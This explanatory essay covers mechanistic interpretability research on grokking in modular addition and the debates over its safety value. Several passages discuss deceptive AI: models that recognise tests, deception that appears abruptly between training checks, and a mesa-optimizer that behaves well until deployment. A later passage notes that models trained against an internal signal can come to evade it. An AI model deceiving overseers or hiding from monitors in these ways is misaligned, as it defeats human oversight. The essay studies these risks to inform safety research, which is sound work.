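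Steering did not require knowing the algorithm the model uses to recognize tests. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the case to argue for simple methods, since steering had worked better than more complex ones.

Nothing comparable has come out of modular addition. Nobody relies on a transformer to add modulo 113, and Nanda concedes in his review that the techniques he used are too specific to be much use on real models. He hoped they would at least help explain how language models add. That has partly come true, since Zhou and colleagues used Fourier analysis on language models, as did Kantamneni and Tegmark. But unlike most of what a language model does, its arithmetic can be checked by anyone with a calculator, so explaining it better removes little risk.

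### Can trained networks be understood?

Nanda thinks the work is valuable mainly because it proves that people can recover a non-trivial and unexpected algorithm from a trained network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk at an AI safety workshop, Nanda (2024) used the work to defend the field's basic hypothesis that models learn algorithms people can understand.

Explaining tiny models is relevant to safety because a model's behaviour may not reveal which mechanism it uses. Developers usually predict what a model will learn by assuming that it will reach a low loss, but that doesn't help when two mechanisms reach the same loss. Nanda and Lieberum see grokking as a small example, because a network can fit its training pairs either by memorizing them or by adding. A deceptive AI system would be a more serious example, because during training it would have a reason to give exactly the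 answers that a trustworthy system gives.

The comparison is limited because testing a network on a handful of unseen pairs can show that it has only memorized, without anyone looking inside it. There is no such simple check for a model that recognizes when it is being tested, so an examination of its internals would have to succeed without one.

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an essay by Hendrycks and Hiscott, challenges the hypothesis most directly. They see AI models as complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, but a person can only work with a short explanation. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce those terabytes to less than a kilobyte. If someone could, they add, the model was probably far larger than it needed to be.

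Modular addition fits their argument better than one might expect. Five frequencies and five amplitudes account for 95% of the variance in the network's logits, so ten numbers approximate what about 227,000 weights compute. This reduction by a factor of more than 20,000 was possible because addition has a short rule. The network was also larger than necessary, and Nanda and Lieberum note that many of its neurons do roughly the same job. Reducing a terabyte to a kilobyte would require a factor of a billion, for tasks without a known rule.

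In response to this kind of scepticism, Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. This is a reason to try, but it doesn't show that the explanations will be short enough to use.

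However, a safety researcher may not need to explain a whole model. Nanda expects large models to contain some structure that people can follow in outline, along with a huge number of rules of thumb. He suspects that goal-seeking would belong to the structured part, because a model is likely to devote many weights to anything so important, though he said nobody had tested this. Hendrycks and Hiscott disagree, arguing that a short explanation has to leave out unusual cases and that dangerous behaviour often arises in those. The small networks trained on arithmetic can't settle this disagreement, because none of them has goals.

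It's also unclear what evidence would count against the hypothesis. When asked whether he had ever tried to falsify it, Nanda answered that it's hard to distinguish a network nobody could understand from one that researchers don't yet have the skill to understand. So failing to understand a network doesn't refute the hypothesis, even though a success like modular addition supports it.

### Useful tools and known answers

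Casper, who had set researchers the two challenges on small networks, argued in 2023 that interpretability should prove itself by producing tools that engineers can use. Explanations of toy networks do badly by this measure. Nanda defended such work in an interview on the podcast AXRP, saying that it can be a mistake to pursue basic science with too definite a goal, since results often prove useful in ways nobody foresaw. Casper and Nanda nonetheless both co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

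Toy networks help to test tools, because a method that gets a known circuit wrong deserves suspicion. But they aren't always necessary for this. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the failure of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a classifier. In 2020, researchers tested the maps directly on an image classifier. They set some of its layers to random values and found that the highlighted parts hardly changed, so the maps could not have reflected what the classifier had learned.

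Also in 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie criticized the routes by which interpretability is supposed to reduce risk. The route that matters most to Nanda is checking whether a particular system is trustworthy. On AXRP, he described how much more useful such a check would become as it got cheaper:

| What interpretability could do | Nanda's view of its value |
|---|---|
| Search one system for signs of misalignment, with two years of work by many people | Reasonably useful |
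| Judge within a day whether a system is deceptive | More useful |
| Provide automatic checks that other alignment researchers can run on their own methods | Further along the same scale |
| Supply a measure that developers can build into training | Further along the same scale |

He thought convincing evidence that an early system was subtly deceptive might also persuade AI companies to be more careful. The analysis of modular addition took a lot of manual work on one tiny network that does a single task, so it comes before even the first row of the table.

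Hendrycks and Hiscott base much of their case on the field's record. In 2021, for example, researchers found that a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished on a different dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months locating the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handle one task, but these parts did worse when the question's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been close to nil and that the field should get fewer resources.

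Hendrycks and Hiscott's examples leave out induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues identified in small models and then found in large ones. This is a scientific success, although it hasn't made any model safer. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start from patterns of activity across many neurons, without first identifying circuits. The steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is closer to this approach than to the analysis of modular addition.

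Nanda himself now sees little value in explaining more networks trained on algorithmic tasks. His review makes an exception for small models that capture an important property of real models. Networks that store features in superposition are a plausible example, because language models seem to store features this way too.

### Sudden abilities and hidden goals

Nanda and Lieberum suggest that most circuits might form abruptly during training, even when a large model's overall loss falls smoothly. If they are right, a dangerous ability such as deceiving people could also appear abruptly.

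If a model learned to deceive suddenly, it would undermine a natural safety plan, which is to test the model repeatedly during training and catch it while it is still bad at deception. Suppose developers run a test every 1,000 steps. If the ability goes from absent to complete within 200 steps, there is only a one in five chance that a test falls within that period. If the ability instead depends on twenty circuits that form one after another over 20,000 steps, about twenty tests will fall within that period.

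Nanda and Lieberum called this idea highly speculative because a dangerous ability may rely on many circuits and so develop gradually. In a later review, Nanda asks for much more evidence from real models. He thinks something like reasoning is probably a mixture of many circuits and won't appear all at once.

One somewhat encouraging result from the small networks is that the circuit for modular addition grew for thousands of epochs before test accuracy rose. A sudden change in behaviour can therefore follow a long period of change inside the network. To use those internal changes as a warning, developers would need a measure that works before anyone knows what the finished circuit looks like.

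A more elaborate argument from 2022 connects grokking to mesa-optimizers. An optimizer is a process that searches for ways to achieve a goal, and a mesa-optimizer is an optimizer produced by another optimizer. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) introduces the idea with evolution, which optimizes animals for fitness but produced humans, who make their own plans and often pursue other goals. The worry is that training could likewise produce a network that plans toward a goal its developers did not choose.

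The argument starts with a network that has memorized what to do in a very large number of situations. A planning circuit forms somewhere inside it and happens to choose the right action in n of them. Let m be the complexity of memorizing one situation, g the complexity of the planning circuit, and s the complexity of specifying where the planner applies. Letting the planner take over those situations makes the network simpler if

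n · m > g + s.

Varma and colleagues' critical dataset size comes from the same comparison, without s. With m = 1, g = 500 and s = 20, regularization favours the planner once it covers more than 520 situations. If the planner then improves, it can take over more situations.

Training constrains only what the planner does, so the planner could have any goal that leads to the right actions during training. If it plans much better than the rest of the network, it may have spare capacity. It might then work out that keeping its influence depends on how it behaves, and behave as the developers want until they deploy the model.

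Experiments on grokking support only part of this. They show that a compact circuit can grow unnoticed and replace a memorized solution that already fits the training data. However, they depend on training the network repeatedly on a small dataset, unlike most pretraining. The argument also allows for a planner that forms before the network has memorized anything, but grokking provides no evidence about that case.

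Modular addition has no counterpart to the step from a circuit to a goal. The filled part of the table normally leaves only one sensible rule, so the circuit that replaces memorization gives the right answers everywhere. Ootani's experiment on tables with whole rows missing is a closer comparison, because the training data did not determine the answers in those rows. Similarly, many goals could fit a model's training equally well. But this problem doesn't depend on grokking, since it exists whether a planner forms suddenly or gradually.

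### Bringing people into the field

The work has clearly attracted researchers. In his review, Nanda reports more than 100 citations in less than a year, though he discounts many as routine. He gives more weight to the several papers that built directly on the result, including those by Chughtai, Zhong, Morwani and Varma and their colleagues. At least one researcher he later supervised told him the paper had brought them into the field.

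Reverse-engineering tiny models is also easy to teach. Nanda and Lieberum recommend that beginners train a transformer on modular subtraction, predict what algorithm it should use, then look for it in the weights. In January 2025, Tim Kolber's slides for a course at Heidelberg University introduced grokking through the papers of Power et al., Liu et al., and Nanda et al. Google Research's *Do machine learning models memorize or generalize?* also analyzes a tiny network for a general audience. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to apply the techniques to the largest models, but argues that starting with small models makes it easier to develop intuitions.

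More interpretability researchers only make AI safer if interpretability is a good use of their time. In his review, Nanda thinks some of the effort going into interpretability might do more good elsewhere in alignment. He still thinks recruiting people is valuable, partly because many of them come for reasons unrelated to alignment and wouldn't otherwise work on it.

### Could the research speed up AI?

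Understanding how networks learn could also help companies build more powerful ones. On AXRP, Nanda said this was by far his best guess at how his work might do harm. He gave the example of S4, a language model design meant to rival the transformer at using information from far back in a text. Its developers compared it with induction heads, and he suspected that research on induction heads had partly inspired it.

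He was even more cautious about the science of deep learning in general, saying he wouldn't be surprised if progress there turned out to be bad for safety overall. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, compared interpretability with research on scaling laws, which predict how a model's loss falls as it gets more data and computing power. Filan thought that safety-minded people had done much of the early work and that others had then used it mainly to train better models. Nanda agreed that scaling laws had plausibly done more harm than good, but he thought the comparison was poor because scaling laws don't help anyone find out whether a model is aligned. He worried most about publishing work closely tied to improving the largest models, and less about work on specific circuits in small ones.

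Other safety researchers raised the concern about grokking in particular. If someone learns why generalization comes late, someone else might change training so that models generalize sooner. Nanda replied that this kind of interpretability work worried him least, because it concerns toy models and is far from the most capable systems. The researcher who had raised the example agreed that the work helps alignment more than it helps capabilities.

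Researchers have since found several ways to shorten the delay, but these methods probably would not help much with pretraining, which mostly has no such delay. The differences between toy networks and commercial models thus limit both the harm and the benefit of this research.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

By 2025, a Google DeepMind team led by Nanda had stopped pursuing the complete reverse engineering of networks, the aim his early work represents. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced the change and said the team would instead work on problems that directly affect whether advanced AI turns out well. In an interview with Wiblin, Nanda said that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. He no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI models are thinking.

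The team's reasons come mostly from its own experience with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features, each ideally meaningful to a person. For much of 2024, the team judged its progress mainly by how accurately the autoencoders reproduced the activations for a given number of active features. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew what a given error implied about how well the autoencoder had captured the model. The team learned more from trying the features on practical tasks. For instance, it had expected a classifier built on a few of these features to cope better with unfamiliar inputs, but this was largely false.

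The team now asks for a proxy task in every project, meaning a task with an objective, measurable result that tracks progress towards the real goal. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had come closer to that goal. A full account of one more arithmetic network would probably fail this test, since it would hardly change anyone's estimate of whether people can detect deception in a large model.

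*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* still allows research driven by curiosity, but recommends limiting the time spent on it, starting in a setting likely to be useful, and then validating the findings on a proxy task. For any task, it recommends trying simple methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning.

Some readers objected that this way of choosing projects discourages major discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, and they might never have started if they had needed a plan to produce useful results within ten years. Others replied that most progress comes in small steps, and that open-ended curiosity about intelligence also helped produce powerful AI. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if interpretability methods have to compete on practical tasks with methods that ignore a model's internals,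 only the research that scores well will survive, whether or not it produces any understanding.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025), whose team at OpenAI trained the weight-sparse transformers, defends the older aim of full understanding. He compares pragmatic methods to finding a software bug by printing out a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which shows the program's state directly and quickly exposes wrong assumptions. He also expects advanced AI to look very different from current models. Researchers who know why a safety method works can better judge whether it will still work on those systems.

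Gao sees small models as a step toward larger ones in this plan. He thinks the field could build a readable model on the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and that studying it would teach researchers a lot about how to build a readable GPT-2. He also argues that the field can measure its progress, for example by replacing parts of a model with their explanations and checking whether performance drops. All current methods score zero on the strictest measures proposed so far.

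A sceptical reader replied to Gao that no person could keep in mind all the detail in a large model. Being certain of even one answer about the model would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it changes that answer. The reader saw little reason to call the work ambitious if it aims only for more reliable answers than simple methods give. They still wanted this research to continue alongside the pragmatic kind, partly because its results may carry over better to future systems.

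Another reader pointed out a weakness in the pragmatic approach. If developers use a signal inside the model to select or train models, they also favour models whose problems no longer show up in that signal. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade this way, and it would let developers correct the cause. This is probably the best safety argument for seeking complete explanations, but they only help if researchers can obtain them for large models in time.

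Research groups have continued to work in both directions. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* expresses confidence that the field can build the tools to design AI systems deliberately, though Goodfire is an interpretability company with a commercial interest in that conclusion. Research on small models also continued after the DeepMind team changed course. ARC's *AlgZoo* and the decomposition of a small language model by Bushnaq and colleagues both appeared in 2026, and ARC has chosen tiny networks for its work on the hardest version of the problem.

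### One GPU and borrowed concepts

The experiments on modular addition needed very little computing power. According to *Grokking on modular addition*, a public set of training runs, 40,000 epochs on addition modulo 113 take about 21 minutes on one Nvidia L4 graphics processor, or roughly three hours on an ordinary processor. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for every token the network reads, or about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations for this run. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens, took about 500 million times as many.

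The work did not need a capable model either. Nanda did it as an independent researcher and published the code as a notebook that runs in a browser. Lieberum had made the problem easier early on by reproducing grokking on modular subtraction, finding that a one-layer transformer without layer normalization was enough, and noticing that its activations were strongly periodic. The mathematics, mainly Fourier transforms and the addition formulas for sines and cosines, was much older than neural networks.

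The concepts were more recent. Nanda and Lieberum say they relied heavily on *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, an Anthropic paper that showed how to describe a transformer's attention heads as separate, interacting parts. Much of their analysis of training was inspired by the discovery that induction heads form abruptly. They also cite curve-detecting circuits in image models as evidence that real networks form mechanisms with many interacting parts. Nanda had learned these methods at Anthropic from Chris Olah, who leads its interpretability research.

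Some of these ideas had started in small models. Nanda said on AXRP that he and his colleagues at Anthropic studied induction heads in small models, then found them in every transformer they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. Finding them in large models showed that the small circuit was worth knowing about, and only a well-funded laboratory could train models that large at the time. Someone with a single graphics processor could have run every experiment on modular addition, but without that laboratory's help would have had to work out much of the method alone.
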